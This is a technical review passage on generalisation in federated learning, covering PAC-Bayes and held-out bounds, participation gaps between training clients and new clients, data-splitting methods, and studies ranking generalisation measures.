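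Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use PAC-Bayes bounds in *When Can Federated Learning Match Centralized Learning?* to compare federated and centralised training. They conclude that, with equal resources, federated training necessarily generalises worse. According to them, only more data can close the gap completely; larger models or more communication rounds cannot. They also conclude that giving new data to existing clients is more efficient than adding clients.

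Upper bounds alone cannot prove that a federated model has a higher risk than a centralised one. If the upper bounds are 12% for the federated model and 10% for the centralised model, the actual risks could still be 3% and 4% respectively. A proof would need a lower bound on the federated risk that exceeds an upper bound on the centralised risk.

The conclusion also cannot hold for every form of federated training. If each client takes one gradient step on all its data per round, FedAvg is the same as gradient descent on the pooled data, so the two models have the same risk. A guaranteed difference in risk would require further conditions, such as several local steps between averages.

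Whether new examples or new clients help more depends on which clients the model is meant for. In the Gaussian location model, extra examples from the same 100 clients hardly improved the estimate, so recruiting new clients is far more efficient if the model is meant for the whole client population.

### Held-out data

Held-out data can certify a single finished model without a PAC-Bayes bound. With 10,000 held-out examples, 100 from each client, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.012 at 95% confidence. A PAC-Bayes bound on 60,000 training examples would match this only if the KL divergence were below about 9, rather than 5,000. The kl form of Hoeffding's inequality is tighter when the measured error is low. For a measured error of 1%, it guarantees a risk of at most about 1.3%.

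These margins apply to new data from participating clients. For the whole client population, each client counts as one independent sample, so testing on 100 held-out clients gives a worst-case margin of about 0.12 for losses between 0 and 1. If the standard deviation of error rates between clients is only 3 percentage points, a normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.005, but this is not strictly guaranteed for finite samples.

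Holding out data leaves only 50,000 of the 60,000 examples for training. If the server also uses the held-out data to choose the best of 100 finished models, the margin rises from 0.012 to 0.019 by a union bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds are most attractive for clients that can spare almost no data for testing. Suppose a client has 20 images. If it trains a classifier on ten and the classifier makes no errors on the other ten, the error rate is at most 26% with 95% confidence. If it trains on all 20 with no training errors and a KL divergence of only 1, the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives 30%. The held-out bound is slightly better even in this case, but its classifier has learned from half as many images.

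## Measured gaps between training, new data and new clients

Measuring the out-of-sample gap requires held-out examples, and measuring the participation gap requires both held-out examples and held-out clients. Most experiments hold out either some examples from every client, which leaves performance on new clients unmeasured, or whole clients, which gives only the sum of the two gaps. Yuan and colleagues therefore used a three-way split, which typically holds out 20% of the clients and then 20% of the examples on each remaining client. In the running example, this leaves 80 participating clients with 480 training and 120 test examples each, and 20 new clients with 600 examples each.

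### Six tasks

Yuan and colleagues trained models on four image tasks and two text tasks. They used EMNIST, which is already divided by writer, once with digits only and once with all 62 characters, with 272 participating writers. In the Shakespeare task, each speaking role is a client and the model predicts the next character of text. In the Stack Overflow task, the model predicts the next word, with 3,425 participating users. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no natural clients, so they grouped the images by visual similarity into 300 and 100 clients respectively. They trained with variants of FedAvg in which the server uses momentum or an adaptive step size.

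| Task | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, new data from the same clients | Accuracy, new clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, all characters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
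| Stack Overflow | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The participation gap is positive in every task and at most 3 percentage points. Even a small gap can matter a lot, since on digits the error rate rises from 0.4% for participating writers to 1.1% for new ones. The two CIFAR figures depend on how finely the grouping algorithm sorted the images, so only the other four tasks give evidence about natural clients, and their gaps are below 1 point.

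In the two-level bounds, the term for new clients is larger than the term for new examples by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. In five of the six tasks, however, the measured gap for new clients is smaller than the gap for new examples. The bounds have to hold for populations in which each client holds 600 copies of one image, and real writers are much more alike than that. For 272 clients and δ = 0.05, the confidence term for new clients alone is 0.074, about ten times the measured gap on digits.

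Participation gaps occur even when no models are averaged. When Yuan and colleagues pooled the participating clients' data and trained centrally, the gap was between 0.4 and 4.3 points, and in four tasks it was larger than with federated training. The gap stayed similar across learning rates and numbers of local passes, and it remained sizeable when they replaced the 18-layer network for CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer one. Moderate weight decay seemed to reduce it.

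Yuan and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the highest sum of accuracy on new data and accuracy on new clients. The held-out clients therefore influenced the choice of model, which may make the gaps look slightly too small.

### More clients or more examples

A further experiment varied the number of participating clients and kept the amount of data per client the same. Accuracy on new clients rose steadily with the number of participants, and the participation gap tended to shrink. But more clients also meant more data, so a second version of the test, on digits, kept the total fixed at roughly 22,000 images. The settings ranged from 5% of the about 3,400 writers contributing 128 images each to 80% contributing eight each.

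The model did better on new writers when more writers shared this total, as the Gaussian location model predicts. It also did better on new images from the participating writers, although it had seen only eight images from each. The uniform bounds for a fixed set of clients do not predict this, because with equal client sizes their confidence term depends only on the total N. The network seems to have learned more about digits in general from the more varied training data.

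### The worst-served clients

Averages can hide clients for whom the model works badly, so Yuan and colleagues also report percentiles of accuracy across clients. On digits, the 5th-percentile accuracy is 100% among participating writers but 91.7% among new writers, which they describe as a longer tail of low accuracies.

This difference could arise even if the model serves no writer badly. An accuracy of 91.7% is 11 out of 12, so the test sets probably contain about 12 digits each. If every participating writer had a true error rate of 0.4% and every new writer had one of 1.1%, then 4.7% of participants and 12.4% of new writers would have at least one error in 12 digits, and the 5th percentiles would be exactly the reported ones. Finding the clients with a high true error rate takes more test data per client.

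Limiting the possible share of badly served clients also requires testing many clients. If none of 20 randomly chosen new clients is badly served, the share in the population could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If none of 680 is badly served, a sample equal to a fifth of the EMNIST writers, the upper limit is 0.44%, or about 44,000 people in a population of ten million.

A random hold-out also doesn't measure how well a model generalises when conditions change. The experimenter picks the held-out clients at random from one dataset, so they come from the same meta-distribution as the participants. Phones that train at night and users who join a year later may come from a different one.

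*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, by Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), reports that a network trained only on the 500 EMNIST writers from the high school reached 88.2% accuracy on new characters from those writers but 75.1% on characters from the census writers. That is a drop of 13.1 points, compared with 0.9 for a random hold-out of the same dataset. A network trained on everyone did better on the census writers than on the high-school writers, so the census writers are not harder to read.

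### Dividing data by label

Yuan and colleagues also compared splitting the EMNIST digits among clients by label with the natural split by writer. With the label split, clients differed more in how often each digit occurred, yet the participation gap almost disappeared. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The reason is that label-based clients draw their images of a given digit from the same pool. Let $e_y$ be the model's error rate on digit y, $\pi_y$ the digit's frequency in the population and $\bar q_y$ its average frequency among participating clients. For error rates and equally weighted clients, the participation gap is then exactly

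$$L_{\text{pop}}-L_{\text{part}}=\sum_y(\pi_y-\bar q_y)\,e_y .$$

The sum can differ from zero only if the participants' overall mix of digits differs from the population's and the model's error rate varies between digits. Suppose each of 100 clients holds two random digits, and the ten error rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The sum is then typically about 0.07 points, a tenth of the gap measured between writers. When each client is a different writer, $e_y$ itself changes from one client to the next, because a new writer may form a 7 in a way that no participant did.

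Yuan and colleagues explain the difference in terms of entropy, which measures how varied a client's images of one digit are. A label-based client has sixes in every style, so a few such clients represent the population, while one writer's sixes share a style. They estimated the entropy with generative models and found it higher for label-based clients, at 48 nats against 44 in one set of figures and 50 against 40 in the other.

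Any bound on the participation gap that measures heterogeneity by label frequencies would rank these two datasets in the wrong order. When each client has only two digits, the total variation distance from the pooled labels is 0.8, yet the participation gap is near zero. The gap is clear when the clients are writers who all use the ten digits equally often, although their label distance is zero. Measuring the distance between whole images instead of labels does not help much, because that distance is close to its maximum for almost any two writers. The variation in the trained model's risk between clients determines the gap, and no distance between datasets measures that variation without reference to the model.

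Label-based splits are a poor test of theorems about new clients, although McMahan and colleagues' experiments show that they test optimisation hard. Wang and colleagues tested their bounds on such splits, so the participation gap in their experiments was probably small.

For datasets without natural clients, Yuan and colleagues propose semantic partitioning. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm splits each label's images into one group per client. A matching step then joins similar groups from different labels, so that one client gets, for example, sixes and sevens in similar handwriting. On CIFAR, this brought back the kind of participation gap seen on naturally divided data.

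### Newer datasets and pretrained models

Researchers have continued to find that label-based splits make federated learning look easier than it is. In *Redefining non-IID Data in Federated Learning for Computer Vision Tasks*, Borazjani, Abdisarabshali and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as estimating depth or finding edges. A room's label hardly matters for these tasks, since a kitchen and a living room can have similar edges. The researchers clustered images by features computed by a network trained for the task, and divided each cluster unevenly among clients. Across seven tasks, this raised FedAvg's final loss by up to about 60%. The increase may come from slower training as well as worse generalisation.

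*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends natural client boundaries wherever possible and warns that a single artificial label split risks overestimating accuracy. *FedDAG* (2026) tests its clustering method on photographs of landmarks divided among 1,000 clients by photographer. But its test of newcomers, in which 20 of 100 clients join after training, divides the data by label and lets each newcomer adapt the model first. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), on recognising human activities, uses "generalisation accuracy" to mean the accuracy of one client's adapted model on the pooled test data of all clients. This cannot reveal a participation gap, because every client contributes 80% of its data to training.

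Some studies report large drops for new clients, mostly with personalised models. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts pretrained image models by training only a small additional input, called a prompt. On CIFAR-100 with ten classes per client, most earlier methods did worse on new clients than on participating ones. pFedPG, which gives each client its own prompt and was not designed for new clients, dropped the most. *pMixFed* (2025) found that two personalised methods, FedAlt and FedSim, performed poorly on clients outside training, and that its own method improved when more clients took part.

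The CIFAR-100 result is consistent with the tiny gaps that Yuan and colleagues found with label-based clients, because they trained one model for all clients. A personalised model can learn which ten classes its client has and ignore the other 90, but this is useless for a new client with different classes. Participation gaps therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

Studies of federated fine-tuning of language models have mostly addressed other questions. *FlowerTune* (2025), a benchmark covering general language, finance, medicine and coding, splits each dataset into shards of about equal size to represent institutions. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) compares federated fine-tuning with pooled training and with training at a single institution. This comparison measures what an institution gains by joining, but not how well the model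 performs at institutions that don't join.

*When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) examines the worst client instead of the average. It divides news articles on four topics among clients by label and concludes that pretrained models widen the accuracy gap between the average and the worst client when the split is extreme. Lower learning rates did not remove the effect. However, all runs used the same random seed, and the worst client's accuracy can change a lot from one seed to another. Each client was also tested on the part of a common test set that covers its topics, so the results do not reflect any differences between clients in style or subject within a topic.

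None of these studies applies the three-way split to naturally divided data. They support the view that new clients can be worse off, and that personalisation can make this much worse. It is still unknown whether a single fine-tuned model has a participation gap of around a point between natural clients. Pretraining on varied data might well shrink the gap, since the model has already been trained on many styles.

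### Live keyboards

Google has tested federated models on real users since the early years of the method. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a model for search suggestions in Google's phone keyboard and compares the metrics from federated training with those from live deployment. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* reports A/B tests in which randomly chosen groups of users got either a federated model or one trained on a server. The tests involved tens of millions of users in American English and Brazilian Portuguese. Such tests include changes in conditions that a fixed dataset leaves out, but because they compare two models, they don't measure the gap between one model's training error and its risk.

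Ro and colleagues ran the largest published test of the agnostic objective, on the Spanish keyboard. To keep the generalisation bound from becoming too loose, they protected three regions instead of individual phones. The server needs only totals per region to adjust the weights. Training ran for 3,000 rounds of 500 phones each and processed about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million phones. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

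| Region | FedAvg, all regions | FedAvg, Argentina only | Agnostic objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Several other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The agnostic objective is meant to minimise the highest loss over all regions. By that criterion, the agnostic model is worse than FedAvg, because the highest perplexity rose from 56.0 in Argentina under FedAvg to 60.6 in the other Latin American countries under the agnostic model. Ro and colleagues present the improvement in Argentina as a success, and it was larger than the improvement from training on Argentina alone.

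The method's results are close to those of the model trained only on Argentina, which suggests that the server gave Argentina too much weight and did not correct this when another region fell behind. The method worked as intended in the simulations. On Stack Overflow, the higher perplexity of the two groups fell slightly, from 53.1 to 52.7, and on EMNIST the lowest accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.9%. In both cases, results got worse for the group that had been better off.

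Their theoretical guarantee for individual phones relies on the strong assumption that each client's distribution is a mixture of the group distributions, which here means that all phones in Argentina produce text from the same distribution. The experiment reports only regional averages, so it does not test this. It also gives no training losses and no separate results for phones outside training, so neither gap can be calculated.

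### Rare communication

Language-model developers use a relative of FedAvg to train one model across several data centres with slow connections between them. In local SGD, each worker takes many steps before the workers average their models. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", adds a second optimiser that treats the averaged change as a gradient. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo runs and accurately predicted the loss of larger models. DiLoCo also did better than ordinary training, in which workers communicate at every step, and cut total communication by a factor of more than 100.

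This is strong evidence that rare averaging need not harm a large model, but it has little bearing on non-IID clients. A developer who owns all the data can shuffle them, so the shards in such runs often have nearly the same distribution. When the distributions are identical, the participation gap is zero by definition. Pretraining also usually uses most of the data only about once, which leaves little room for an out-of-sample gap. These runs therefore mainly compare how well the two methods optimise.

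Two hospital studies tried different amounts of local training on data that differed between clients, and got opposite results. *Navigating real-world challenges* trained models on tissue images from three patient cohorts. The average score for outlining tumours, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.55 with one local pass per round to 0.67 with five and 0.75 with twenty. The run time also rose, from 4 days to 25, so the improvement may come from more training rather than from less frequent averaging. For detecting immune cells, the score rose from 0.67 with one pass to 0.71 with five, and twenty brought no further gain.

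In *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, which also had three sites, performance dropped abruptly with more than one local pass per round. Longer training helped some sites and harmed others. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule about how often to average, and the theory of communication rounds does not provide one.

Both studies tested on held-out data from the participating hospitals. With three sites, leaving one out would give only one observation of a new client per trained model. Estimating a participation gap requires a larger network of hospitals. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that evaluates tumour-segmentation models across many institutions.

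### Whether bounds rank models correctly

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it is larger for models that generalise worse. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and dropout, giving 2,187 combinations. They stopped each run at the same training loss, and nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly. Ranking the networks by generalisation gap is therefore almost the same as ranking them by test error.

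They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A measure can get a fairly high τ by tracking only one setting. For example, a measure based only on network depth would score 0.36. They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged it over the seven settings. The depth-only measure then scores 0.11.

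| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ for single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies together how far each layer can stretch a vector, put about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. VC dimension was also negatively correlated with the gap, because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection. Measures based on sharpness (how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in the weights) did best, with the top one putting about 74% of pairs in the right order.

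Later studies were less encouraging. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested whether 24 measures work in every experimental setting instead of on average, and found that none did across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On SVHN alone, some worked in 90% of the settings. *Position* found that switching the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent to Adam could change a network's path norm from about 10⁵ to about 0.1, with little effect on its test error. The PAC-Bayes measure was more stable but had nearly the same value on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. A different PAC-Bayes bound followed the difficulty of the dataset. It depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels, so it has the same value for two networks that differ only in how they were trained.

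A measure's correlation with test error can depend on which data it was computed from. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the main part of one bound had a correlation of 0.99 with test error on ImageNet when computed from validation images, but 0.79 when computed from training images. A simpler bound computed from training data alone also reached 0.79, the same as the training error itself, so it added no information about which model was better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a stronger correlation for its measure than for other sharpness measures, but the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the paper reports the result for the setting that gave the highest correlation. A fair comparison would choose the parameter on one set of models and test it on another.

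Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of federated models. *From Optimization to Generalization* (2024) tries to make generalisation fairer by equalising sharpness across clients, but it relies on earlier work with centralised training for the link between sharpness and generalisation. The bounds of Achituve and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues did follow the measured results, but both studies mainly varied the amount of data or the number of clients. Almost any bound falls when those increase, and so does the error.

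A federated study would have to vary the number of local steps, the participation rate and the way the data are divided. Its outcome could also depend on the stopping rule, as it did for Kavian and colleagues. It would have to rank the two gaps separately, because a measure computed from the weights and the pooled training data has the same value whether the model is next used by one of the 100 writers or by a new one.
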